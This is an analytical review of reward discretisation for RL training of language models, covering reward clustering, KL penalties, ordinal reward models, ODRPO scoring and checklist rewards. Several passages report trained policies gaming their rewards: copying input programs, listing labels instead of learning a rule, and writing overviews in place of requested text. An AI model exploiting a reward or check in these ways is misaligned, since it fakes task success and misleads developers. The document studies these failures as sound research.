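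Under that test, three of the eight comparisons on MATH are improvements: GRM at $\beta=0.01$, ArmoRM at $\beta=0.05$ and, barely, Skywork V1 at $\beta=0.05$, where the two ranges meet at 52.2. The other seven must come from the 16 comparisons on GSM8K and IFEval.

Ten improvements in 24 comparisons is more than would be expected by chance. If discretising had no effect, and scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions, about 4% of comparisons would pass the overlap test as improvements and another 4% as regressions, or about one of each in 24.

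However, the 24 comparisons aren't independent. They come from only eight pairs of training conditions, with every policy tested on all three benchmarks, so an unusually good or bad set of runs can affect three comparisons at once. Ten improvements could come from as few as four pairs.

Three runs per condition also give little certainty about any single comparison. If discretisation had no effect, all three discretised runs would still beat all three raw ones one time in twenty. Under Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, only one of the three improvements on MATH would be significant at the 5% level, the gain of 6.4 points for GRM. The test is cautious with so few runs, and the gain for ArmoRM at $\beta=0.05$ is probably real as well. If the reported figures are ordinary sample standard deviations, ArmoRM's three raw runs must each have scored at most about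 40%, and its three discretised runs at least about 43%.

### Collapsed runs

The overlap test can also miss a serious failure. Suppose two of three runs do as well as before and the third loses $c$ points. The average falls by $c/3 \approx 0.33c$, but the standard deviation is $c/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58c$. Because the fall in the average is smaller than the standard deviation, a single collapsed run can never count as a regression, however bad it is.

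Viswanathan and colleagues report that one run with discretised rewards failed for Skywork V2 at $\beta=0.05$. The average of 33.4 and standard deviation of 28.3 are consistent with two runs at about 50% and one near zero. Their test counts an 18-point fall in the average as maintained performance, but a developer who can do only one training run would want to know that one of the three failed.

The same arithmetic can hide improvements. With ArmoRM at $\beta=0.01$, discretising doubled the average score, from 19.1 to 38.0, but this also counts as maintained because the raw runs varied so much. An average of 19.1 with a standard deviation of 27.0 implies that one raw run scored about 50% and the other two scored less than 8% each. The discretised runs were much more consistent, which made a very bad result less likely here. However, none could have scored above about 41%, so the best raw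 run beat all of them.

Viswanathan and colleagues explain that in the failed runs, the policies answered the worked examples in the test prompts instead of the question that followed. They name two cases with discretised rewards, the Skywork V2 run and ArmoRM at $\beta=0.01$, and say that the same failure affected the raw-reward policies. A policy with a low MATH score may therefore have stopped answering the right question rather than lost its ability to do maths. Part of ArmoRM's large gain may come from runs that avoided this failure.

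### Better than no training?

A policy trained on discretised rewards can beat one trained on raw rewards and still be worse than the model both started from. On MATH, this happened in the three cases where discretising helped most. With GRM at $\beta=0.01$, training on raw rewards reduced the score from 47.2 to 39.5, and discretising recovered 6.4 of the 7.7 lost points. With ArmoRM, discretising recovered about two-thirds of the loss at $\beta=0.01$ and more than nine-tenths at $\beta=0.05$. None of these policies matched the original Llama model on average.

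Discretising made little difference where training on raw rewards already worked. With Skywork V1 at $\beta=0.05$, discretised rewards gave a MATH score of 52.6, the highest in the experiment, and raw rewards gave 51.9. With GRM at the same $\beta$, discretised rewards improved on the starting model by 1.8 points and raw rewards by 1.3. On this benchmark, discretising mostly limited the harm from reward models that were unreliable on maths.

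Discretising may limit harm by making the policy learn less. The starting model scored 47.2 on MATH, 26.4 points above the raw ArmoRM policy at $\beta=0.05$. The discretised ArmoRM policy scored 45.1, so most of its advantage over the raw policy could have come from staying close to the starting model. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretising may slow learning and reduce a model's peak ability. But slower learning can't be the whole explanation, because the discretised Skywork V1 policy improved on the starting model by 5.4 points, more than the raw one did.

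Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. If the policy trained on discretised rewards were still better, it would have learned something better from the reward. If the two policies were equally good, stopping training on the raw rewards earlier would give the same result. Viswanathan and colleagues compare the policies at given points in training rather than at equal KL divergence, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

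A stronger KL penalty is another simple alternative, and on MATH it did better than clustering for three of the four reward models. The table shows the effect of each change relative to a policy trained on raw rewards at $\beta=0.01$.

| Reward model | Raw reward, β = 0.01 | Discretised, β still 0.01 | Raw reward, β raised to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
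| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |

The effects of raising $\beta$ and discretising should partly overlap, because the formula for the optimal policy divides every score difference by $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the influence of a false difference to a fifth, which leaves less for discretising to remove. The gain from discretising did shrink at the higher $\beta$, from 6.4 points to 0.5 for GRM and from 1.6 to 0.7 for Skywork V1. ArmoRM is the exception. Its raw-reward policies did badly at both settings, and only discretising helped much.

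The stronger penalty's success is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. The penalty may just have limited how far the policy moved by the end of training. A higher $\beta$ needs no extra passes through the reward model, so developers have reason to try it before clustering.

### Is oversensitivity the cause?

If oversensitivity makes a reward model less useful for training, as Viswanathan and colleagues suggest, then less specific reward models should produce worse policies. Their four models fit this idea. With raw rewards at $\beta=0.01$, the policies' MATH scores follow the order of the reward models' specificity on Ties, with Skywork V2 highest, followed by Skywork V1, GRM and ArmoRM.

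But ranking the reward models by discriminative ability gives almost the same order. It puts Skywork V1 slightly ahead of Skywork V2, which is exactly the order of the raw-reward scores at $\beta=0.05$. With only four reward models, these rankings can't show which property matters. ArmoRM is worst on both measures, so its policies may have failed because it is oversensitive, because it is less accurate, or for some other reason.

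The effect of clustering on GRM is better evidence, because on Ties it sharply raised specificity but lowered discriminative ability. If only discriminative ability mattered, the policy should have become worse. Instead, its MATH score rose by 6.4 points at $\beta=0.01$ and hardly changed at $\beta=0.05$. This supports the idea that false differences had been harmful, although slower learning could also explain the result.

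Of the four reward models, Skywork V2 gained the least from clustering on Ties, and Viswanathan and colleagues note that it also benefited least in training. A reward model that gains little from clustering on a small set of tied answers may also gain little from it in training, though one example is not enough to rely on.

### Chat, variety and other training methods

Half of the training prompts came from real conversations, but all three benchmarks test maths or checkable instructions. Nobody judged whether the policies improved at conversation, advice or essays. Developers most need a learned reward for these tasks, and merging close scores is most likely to discard real differences in them.

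Other work on reward models has measured chat quality directly. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests a different remedy, regularising the reward model's training. It evaluates the resulting policies with a separate gold preference model and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference system. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the remedy made answers 40% shorter and raised the win rate by 7%. It would be useful to have both measurements for discretised rewards, because length is a common example of a feature that policies exploit. AlpacaEval can't replace human ratings, though, because its judge is a language model.

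The benchmarks also don't test the theory's most direct prediction, that equally good answers should keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. One could test this by sampling many answers to a prompt such as the Wimbledon question and checking whether all six champions still appear. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong gives the same score to a policy that always names Djokovic and one that names each of the six in different samples.

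The comparison on public reward models also doesn't include three simpler treatments of the scores (clipping, the median split and clustering without dropout), so it can't show how much of the benefit depends on this way of finding classes. Training a policy with a verifier on the maths prompts would also have shown how much improvement was possible.

Viswanathan and colleagues list using only one base model and one learning algorithm among their limitations. The choice of GRPO may matter a good deal, because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which magnifies the differences between near-tied answers. RLOO, used in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and in its basic form does not divide by the standard deviation. A reward gap of 0.02 then stays small next to a gap of 5, so discretising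 would have less to correct.

The base model was also already good at these tasks, so training could improve it only a little but could make it much worse. A weaker starting model might benefit more from the fine distinctions in a raw score, because many of its answers would differ in real quality.

The team that designed the method carried out all 48 runs. On 26 June 2026, the paper's Hugging Face page linked to no trained models or datasets. The four reward models and the training prompts are public, so other researchers could repeat the main comparison. Ideally, they would use more than three seeds and report every collapsed run separately.

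## When does coarsening do harm or fail to help?

On MATH, discretising lowered the average score only with Skywork V2, where one run collapsed. But a maths answer is either right or wrong, so a reward with few levels can represent its quality almost completely. Tasks with many grades of quality are a harder test of discretising, because a coarse reward may give the same score to answers of different quality.

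### Lost detail

The clearest measurement of lost detail comes from an image task. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a box around the object in a photograph. The reward was the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size have an overlap of 0.5 when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width, and 0.9 when the shift is about a twentieth of the width.

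They trained on the overlap itself and on two-level rewards that equalled 1 for an overlap above 0.5 or above 0.75. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which the overlap of the trained network's box exceeded each threshold.

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous overlap | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Cut at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
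| Cut at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Each two-level reward did as well as the continuous one up to its own threshold and worse beyond it. Once a box passes the threshold, getting closer doesn't increase its reward, so the network got no training signal to improve it further. Drawing more samples per image in training didn't close the gap.

These runs paired the continuous reward with a new objective, TailRL, instead of GRPO. TailRL maximises the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. With a two-level reward, it reduces to the log-probability of success, so the comparison changes the reward but not the kind of objective. But the 0.39 result may not carry over to GRPO. With the same continuous reward, GRPO and RLOO did worse at 1,024 samples per image than TailRL did at 16, at least on average overlap and on the 0.5 test.

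A policy may also fail to learn the finer distinctions in a continuous reward. In another experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the new program's speed-up over the original, or 0 if the new program was incorrect. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy its input, which reliably earns 1, while with TailRL it reached an average reward of 2.92. Discretising this reward would have removed detail that the GRPO policy wasn't using.

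The best reply to the box experiment is that overlap is an accurate reward. The computer calculates it from the correct box, so an overlap of 0.9 is better than one of 0.8, whereas a higher score from a learned reward model may not mean a better response. The experiment therefore shows how much discretising hurts when there is no error to remove. A fairer test would add a repeatable error to the overlap, such as a bonus for boxes near the centre of the picture, and find how large the error must be before the two-level reward does better.

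A single threshold is the most extreme form of discretising. A reward with steps at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would probably have avoided much of the performance loss, and reward clustering can produce that many classes if the scores are far enough apart.

### Groups that carry no signal

GRPO learns nothing from the reward when a whole group ties. With a two-level reward, suppose each response independently has probability $p$ of landing in the upper class. A group of $n$ responses then ties with probability

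$$p^n+(1-p)^n$$

With groups of eight, the size that Viswanathan and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of groups tie when $p$ is 50%, but 43% tie at 90% and 66% at 95%. Ties are therefore most common on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Larger groups tie much less often (at 90%, about one in 850 groups of 64 would tie), but they take more compute to generate.

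Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make a more general argument for keeping rewards spread out. They argue that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model good for training, because the policy also needs variance in the rewards of its own responses. A simple version of the reasoning starts from the gradient of the expected reward for one prompt:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

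Here $\bar r$ is the average reward. If the length of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is at most $C$, the length of the whole gradient is at most $C$ times the standard deviation of the reward. Training will therefore be very slow with a reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. In a limited training run, a less accurate model with more widely spread scores can produce a better policy.

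Merging scores removes variance, so this looks like an argument against discretising. But variance has two parts. In the theory of Viswanathan and colleagues, with a gap of $s$ between good and bad answers, an error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a proportion $p$ of good answers, the variance of the raw scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=p(1-p)\,s^2+\sigma^2$$

Part of the variance in reward comes from differences between the classes, and the rest comes from differences within them. Only differences between classes can improve the policy, since moving probability from one answer to an equally good one adds no utility. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the two parts are equal when half the policy's answers are good. Differences between classes account for only 16% of the variance once 95% of answers are good, and about 4% at 99%. So late in training, most of the remaining spread is error. GRPO's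 normalisation scales that error up to full-sized advantages. A small spread therefore doesn't slow GRPO down as it slows RLOO, and only an exact tie removes GRPO's signal completely.

The distinction also bears on the loss term that Huang and colleagues use to counter near-ties. The term standardises the scores in a group, turns them into probabilities and lowers their entropy. Standardising removes the scale, so the width of the raw spread doesn't affect the term. Its value is lower when one response stands out from the rest than when the scores are evenly spaced. It would therefore encourage the reward model to score one answer above the others even when all the answers in a group are equally good.

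### Are tied answers really equal?

The reply about variance holds only if the tied answers are equally good. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConRub-Med* for rewards that produce ties without being discretised. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model mostly on open-ended medical questions. A larger model graded each answer against a list of about 11 criteria, giving 1 for a point covered correctly, 0 for a missing point and −1 for a wrong one. The reward was the average of these scores minus a penalty for excessive length, so for most answers it could take only a limited number of values.

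The share of groups in which all eight answers tied rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the prompts to 7.73% in the third. By then, 85.2% of the ties were at full marks. In most of these groups the policy had no criteria left to satisfy, which is a milder problem than failing to learn from hard questions.

To check whether tied answers differed in quality, Zhu and colleagues split each tied group into four pairs and asked a judge model to pick the better answer in each. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. The judge had a consistent preference in 120 of the 3,388 pairs (3.5%), and these came from only 90 of the 847 groups. Most of the tied answers were apparently about equally good, although a judge that couldn't detect medical errors would also produce few consistent preferences.

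The training results seem to contradict this. Using the 120 preferences as advantages barely changed the average on medical benchmarks (51.51 to 51.76), but it raised the average on three general benchmarks from 62.96 to 74.27. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise to the recovered signal. Nearly all of it came from IFEval (44.36 to 74.68). The 90 groups are about 0.6% of all training groups, and each condition had only one training run. IFEval scores also varied widely between their other runs, from 44 to 83, and the untrained model scored 87. A 30-point change from so few groups needs to be repeated before it counts as evidence that ties harm training.

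Stronger evidence comes from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), who did the reverse of discretising in *Hybrid Reinforcement* by starting with a verifier's two-level reward for maths answers and adding detail from a reward model. Accepted answers earn a reward in a narrow band around 1 and rejected answers in a narrow band around 0, and the reward model decides the position inside each band. The bands don't overlap, so a rejected answer can never earn more than an accepted one.

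Qwen3-4B-Base was trained separately on problems whose answers a program can easily check and on problems whose answers a program often can't easily check. The table shows average scores on tests of both kinds of problem.

| Training problems | Test problems | Verifier only | Reward model only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
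| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

A two-level reward can be worse than a continuous one. In the third row, the two-level verifier reward alone left the policy slightly below its starting score of 48.2, while the continuous reward model, supposedly less reliable, raised the score by 7 points. The combined reward did best in every row.

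However, the verifier's lower level isn't a true utility class, because it contains both right and wrong answers. On a separate set of hard-to-check problems, one version of the verifier rejected about a third of the correct answers and another rejected nearly 90% of them. Scores inside the rejected band can therefore separate answers that belong to different utility classes. Tao and colleagues found in their ablation that detail among rejected answers mattered more than detail among accepted ones, which fits this reading. Adding detail to the rejected band raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the others.

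Tao and colleagues also point out that wrong answers range from near misses to nonsense, so a policy can learn from partial progress. This is a good reason to use several reward levels for poor answers, but a much weaker reason to make fine distinctions among good ones, where oversensitivity does harm. The narrow band doesn't prevent that harm in standard GRPO, because when the verifier accepts every answer in a group, dividing by the standard deviation expands the band again, however narrow it was.

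### A threshold that is too low or too high

Tao and colleagues also tested a reward model as a verifier. They used AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained for maths, to score 750 answers to 250 hard-to-check maths problems, and counted every answer at or above a threshold as correct.

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
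| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The choice of threshold changes accuracy by less than four points, but it has a large effect on which errors occur. At a threshold of 1, nearly half the wrong answers receive full reward, and at 7, more than a third of the correct answers receive none. Accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer 3 to 5, but a policy trained at 3 would find many more wrong answers that are rewarded than one trained at 5.

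If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, the rates in these four rows imply that the reward model separates the two classes with a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 1.2 to 1.5. This is well below the break-even point of 2.4, so even the best threshold would separate the classes less well, relative to the noise, than the raw scores do. The estimate may be too low because it pools answers to different problems, whose scores have no common zero point.

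A strict threshold makes ties more likely. In the C++ task, rewarding only programs that are both correct and faster would remove the policy's incentive to copy its input, but just 2.1% of the initial programs would qualify. If every problem had the same success rate, 71% of groups of 16 would contain no successes and would give the policy nothing to learn from.

A threshold can also be too lenient, as 0.5 was in the box experiment. A threshold of 0.75 did as well on the easiest test and far better on the two stricter ones. The best threshold is strict, but not so strict that the policy rarely reaches it, and it should rise as the policy improves. Reward clustering can move its boundaries in this way, but someone still has to choose the distance $\Delta$.

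Someone who doesn't know where the threshold belongs could average over several. Ramasubramanian and colleagues base their method on the fact that a reward between 0 and 1 is the average of all the two-level rewards with thresholds in that range:

$$r=\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[r>\tau]\,d\tau$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[r>\tau]$ is 1 if the reward exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging this term over only the plausible thresholds, say from 0.4 to 0.6, gives a reward that rises steadily across that range and is flat outside it. This avoids relying on a single threshold, but false differences in reward inside the range still affect training.

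### Wrong answers in the top class

No choice of levels helps when the reward model ranks a wrong answer among the best. Verifiers are the clearest example, because they have only two levels and policies still learn to exploit them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a task in which a model must work out a general rule from labelled examples. Models often skip the rule and list the label of each example instead. The verifier checks only the labels, so it accepts the list.

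Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, but the probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 90% while $q$ rises from 30% to 60%, the average reward rises by half, but the probability of a correct response falls from 42% to 36%.

The exact solution of KL-penalised training would keep $q$ where it was in the reference policy. Moya and colleagues instead follow the policy's path under gradient ascent without a penalty, and there $q$ can grow. The simplest case has one correct accepted answer, one wrong accepted answer and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. Their general formula then becomes

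$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

Training favours whichever accepted answer is already more common, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. The wrong answer's share of accepted answers therefore grows whenever it starts above one half. If the policy starts with 80% probability on the wrong accepted answer, 10% on the correct one and 10% on the rejected one, the correct answer loses probability even as the average reward rises.

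In a language model, the danger can begin earlier because all responses depend on the same weights. An update that makes correct responses more likely may give an even larger boost to wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues call this leakage, and with enough of it, these wrong responses can become more common even if they are rare at first. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

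Discretising removes reward differences within a class, so it can't correct this kind of error, which puts an answer in the wrong class. The problem is likely to be worse for a discretised reward model than for a rule-based verifier. Even at the strictest threshold that Tao and colleagues tried, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 18.1% of wrong answers, whereas none of their rule-based verifiers accepted more than 1.6%.

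Developers can't detect these errors from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same prompts, responses and rewards. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Since correctness affects training only through the verifier, both cases produce identical records, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted responses without also reducing correct ones. This limit also applies to a KL penalty, because it uses only the policy's probabilities.

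They propose auditing some of the accepted responses, by checking whether they are really correct, and adding a correction that pushes the policy away from the errors. In the language-model experiment, this reversed the fall in correctness. Audits would help a discretised reward model in the same way, but they would require the correctness labels that clustering was meant to make unnecessary.

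## Can the scorer be trained or prompted to give classes directly?

Reward clustering groups the continuous scores of a trained reward model into discrete levels. Researchers can also introduce levels earlier, by training on graded labels or by asking a language model for marks or yes/no answers. None of these methods yields exact utility classes, but each changes which false differences in reward reach the policy.

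### Training on graded preferences

Some annotators record how strongly they prefer one response as well as which one they prefer. In the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, each comparison has one of seven labels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Ordinary Bradley-Terry training uses only which response was preferred. Developers have tried to use the strength of the preference too, by requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences or giving those comparisons more weight, but they had to choose the gaps and weights by hand.

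Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn these quantities from the labels. Their method is a form of ordinal regression, which predicts categories that have an order but no fixed spacing. Let $s=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ be the score gap between two responses. Six thresholds, $\zeta_{-3}<\zeta_{-2}<\zeta_{-1}<\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$, divide the possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each label. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the probability that an annotator calls the responses equal is

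$$P(\text{equal})=\sigma(\zeta_1-s)-\sigma(\zeta_{-1}-s)$$

The other labels have the same form with different thresholds. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Under Bradley-Terry, every label widens the winner's lead without limit. With thresholds symmetric around zero, an "equal" label instead pulls the two scores together, because its loss is lowest at a gap of zero. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 2, its loss is lowest at 1.25, so it shrinks larger gaps and widens smaller ones. Only the strongest label on each side still widens the gap without limit. Multiplying every score and threshold by the same large number can also lower the loss, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds.

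They trained three language models on each of the two datasets and compared the method with three hand-tuned alternatives on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two tests of whether a reward model prefers the better response. The version with symmetric thresholds scored highest in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, it did modestly better than the best alternative, scoring 78.5% against 76.8% on RewardBench and 63.8% against 62.8% on RM-Bench.

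The method still worked well when annotators graded consistently too harshly or too generously, because its thresholds can move to compensate. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels.

They also report that the method's mistakes are much smaller. When the Bradley-Terry model scored the worse response higher on RewardBench, the gap averaged 3.83 points, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. The two models' scores may not be comparable, though, because the penalty on thresholds also limits the scale of the ordinal model's scores. A fairer comparison would first divide each model's errors by the typical spread of its scores.

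Ordinal reward models apply thresholds to the gap between two responses' scores, but each response's own score remains real-valued. This makes them different from discretised models, although Viswanathan and colleagues call the two "structurally identical". Two equally good responses will rarely tie, and GRPO can still turn a tiny gap between them into full-sized advantages. Training on "equal" labels should make such gaps smaller, but Afsharrad and colleagues don't measure specificity, and they don't train a policy in their main experiments.

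They tested whether thresholds could be added to a finished reward model by freezing three conventionally trained models, fitting thresholds to their score gaps and predicting the labels of 448 new comparisons. The best of the three was right about 16% of the time, against 30% for the jointly trained model. Guessing one of the seven labels at random would be right 14% of the time, and two of the frozen models did worse than that. The result suggests that these models' score gaps carried little usable information about preference strength, or that the fitting went badly. It is not direct evidence against reward clustering, which only has to group similar responses to one prompt.

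The two methods could also be combined by using the threshold $\zeta_1$ as the distance $\Delta$ in reward clustering. This threshold is a natural choice because it is the gap at which annotators begin to prefer one response. Using it would also base $\Delta$ on thousands of human labels instead of a few handwritten prompts. Neither paper reports trying this.

### Marks out of ten

A language model can grade responses without special training when prompted for a whole number from 1 to 10. Two responses graded 7 then get the same reward. But the model's output is partly random, so it may grade the same response 7 one time and 5 the next.

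Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured how often this happens. They generated eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade every response 16 times. They measured agreement between the 16 rounds with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every round ranks the responses identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median W was 0.614, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of rounds. In the worst cases, the marks for a single response had a standard deviation of about 4.5, close to the maximum possible on this scale.

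W can be low even for a good grader, because small random changes in the marks are enough to reorder eight responses that are about equally good. Unlike a trained reward model's errors, these errors are drawn anew with each grading, so they tend to cancel over many updates.

Even so, one stray mark can distort a GRPO update by changing the mean and standard deviation of its whole group. ODRPO (ordinal decomposition for robust policy optimisation) limits this by splitting a mark into a series of pass-or-fail tests, one for each level $k$:

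$$r_i^{(k)}=\mathbf{1}[r_i\ge k],\qquad A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

Here $\mu^{(k)}$ is the share of the group that reaches level $k$, and $\sigma^{(k)}$ is the standard deviation of the passes and fails at that level. A mark of 7 counts as a pass at levels 1 to 7 and a fail at levels 8 to 10.

Suppose answer A deserves an 8 and answers B, C and D each deserve a 7, but the grader mistakenly gives D a 2. All four answers pass levels 1 and 2, and none pass levels 9 and 10, so these levels contribute nothing. At each of levels 3 to 7, A, B and C pass and D fails. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer gets 0.58 and D gets −1.73. Only A passes level 8, so it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The table shows the totals, with the correctly graded group for comparison.

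| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| ODRPO advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Marks with the error | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| GRPO advantage | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1.71 |
| ODRPO advantage | 4.62 | 2.31 | 2.31 | −9.24 |

With GRPO, the error in D's mark shrinks A's lead over B from 2.31 to 0.43. With ODRPO, the lead stays at 2.31 because only level 8 separates A from B, and D fails that level with or without the error. But ODRPO doesn't protect D, whose large penalty is entirely undeserved.

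Patel and colleagues then rescale the totals across the whole batch instead of within each group. A group whose marks differ by one point gets its advantages from a single level, so this rescaling keeps them small compared with those of a group whose marks differ by five points. ODRPO therefore reduces the influence of small differences without merging any marks, but it does this to real differences as well as false ones.

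The full method also weights the levels. One version, Gini weighting, favours levels that about half the group reaches. Another, Gini-Med, also gives less weight to levels below the group's median mark. In the example, D's penalty is twice the size of A's advantage under both GRPO and unweighted ODRPO, and about 1.5 times the size under Gini-Med.

Patel and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, computing advantages with either GRPO or MaxRL. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In all four combinations, Gini-Med raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 14.8% is a relative improvement on one factual-accuracy benchmark, from 14.2% to 16.3%, in the MaxRL runs with the larger model. Plain GRPO scored 19.0% on that benchmark with the same model. The paper doesn't report the spread across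 repeated runs for its main results, so gains of about a point are uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from resisting noise. Patel and colleagues tried removing the noise by grading each response many times and using the most common mark. With MaxRL, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 53.2% to at most 54.6%, while Gini-Med reached 57.2% with a single mark per response and 59.8% with 32. If noisy marks had been the main problem, repeated grading should have closed most of the gap, so the weighting of the levels may matter more.

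### Checklists and rubrics

A grader can answer specific questions about a response, such as "Is the text in Spanish?", instead of giving an overall mark. Vijay Viswanathan led an earlier paper on this approach, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). For each of 130,000 instructions, a 72-billion-parameter model read several responses of varying quality, wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail, and weighted each item. The same model then graded new responses on every item, with help from a program where one could check the answer.

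The items are yes/no questions, but the judge scored each one from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts, and the final reward was a weighted average of the item scores, so the rewards were not discrete. The researchers used this reward only to pick the better response in each pair, then trained the policy on the winners and losers with direct preference optimisation. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, which removed most near-ties before training.

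On RewardBench, the checklists predicted human preferences less well than two leading reward models did. On safety, for example, the checklists scored 71.4%, while a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.0% and ArmoRM 90.5%. The trained policies, which all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranked in a different order. The table gives their scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
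|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled win rate) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Training on checklists gave the best results on FollowBench and InFoBench, which, like a checklist, test whether a response meets detailed instructions. Checklists were also the only reward that improved the starting model on every benchmark. But Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation, by more than four points on AlpacaEval.

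The paper suggests a reason for the checklist policies' improvement that anticipates the work on discretising. The caption to a set of example scores describes reward models as "too sensitive" and checklists as "stable". In one example, two responses both provide the requested sentence containing the word "dense". Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. The explanation is a conjecture based on three prompts. The paper doesn't measure how often either method gives equally good responses very different scores, and the policies may have improved for a simpler reason, such as the detail in the criteria.

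The same paper also shows that low sensitivity is not enough. Without a checklist, the same 72-billion-parameter judge also gave both "dense" sentences a score of 100, but it gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of multilingual gibberish. The policy trained on its scores got 76.1% on InFoBench, which was worse than the starting model.

Policies can also exploit checklists. In early runs, some policies satisfied the items by writing an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. The researchers then gave every checklist an extra item that requires a direct answer. The method also takes a lot of compute, as grading took about four days on eight H100 processors.

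*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses similar criteria with GRPO, so the grader scores the policy's new responses during training. It describes rubrics as a middle ground between right-or-wrong rewards and preference rankings. The reward is discrete only if the grader gives each criterion a discrete mark. Even then, a long list of weighted criteria can produce many different totals.

*Chasing the Tail* also recommends rubrics. Its theoretical analysis traces overoptimisation to errors among the highest-scoring responses, where a reward model can't reliably tell excellent responses from merely great ones. The paper proposes writing rubrics that can make this distinction. This seems to argue against coarse rewards, because merging the top responses into one class gives up the distinction. Merging is the better choice only when no grader can make the distinction reliably.

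### Correcting the flips

With only two reward levels, a grader can err by accepting a bad response or rejecting a good one. Anyone with some correctly labelled responses can estimate both error rates. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, used these rates to correct the reward, adapting a technique from supervised learning.

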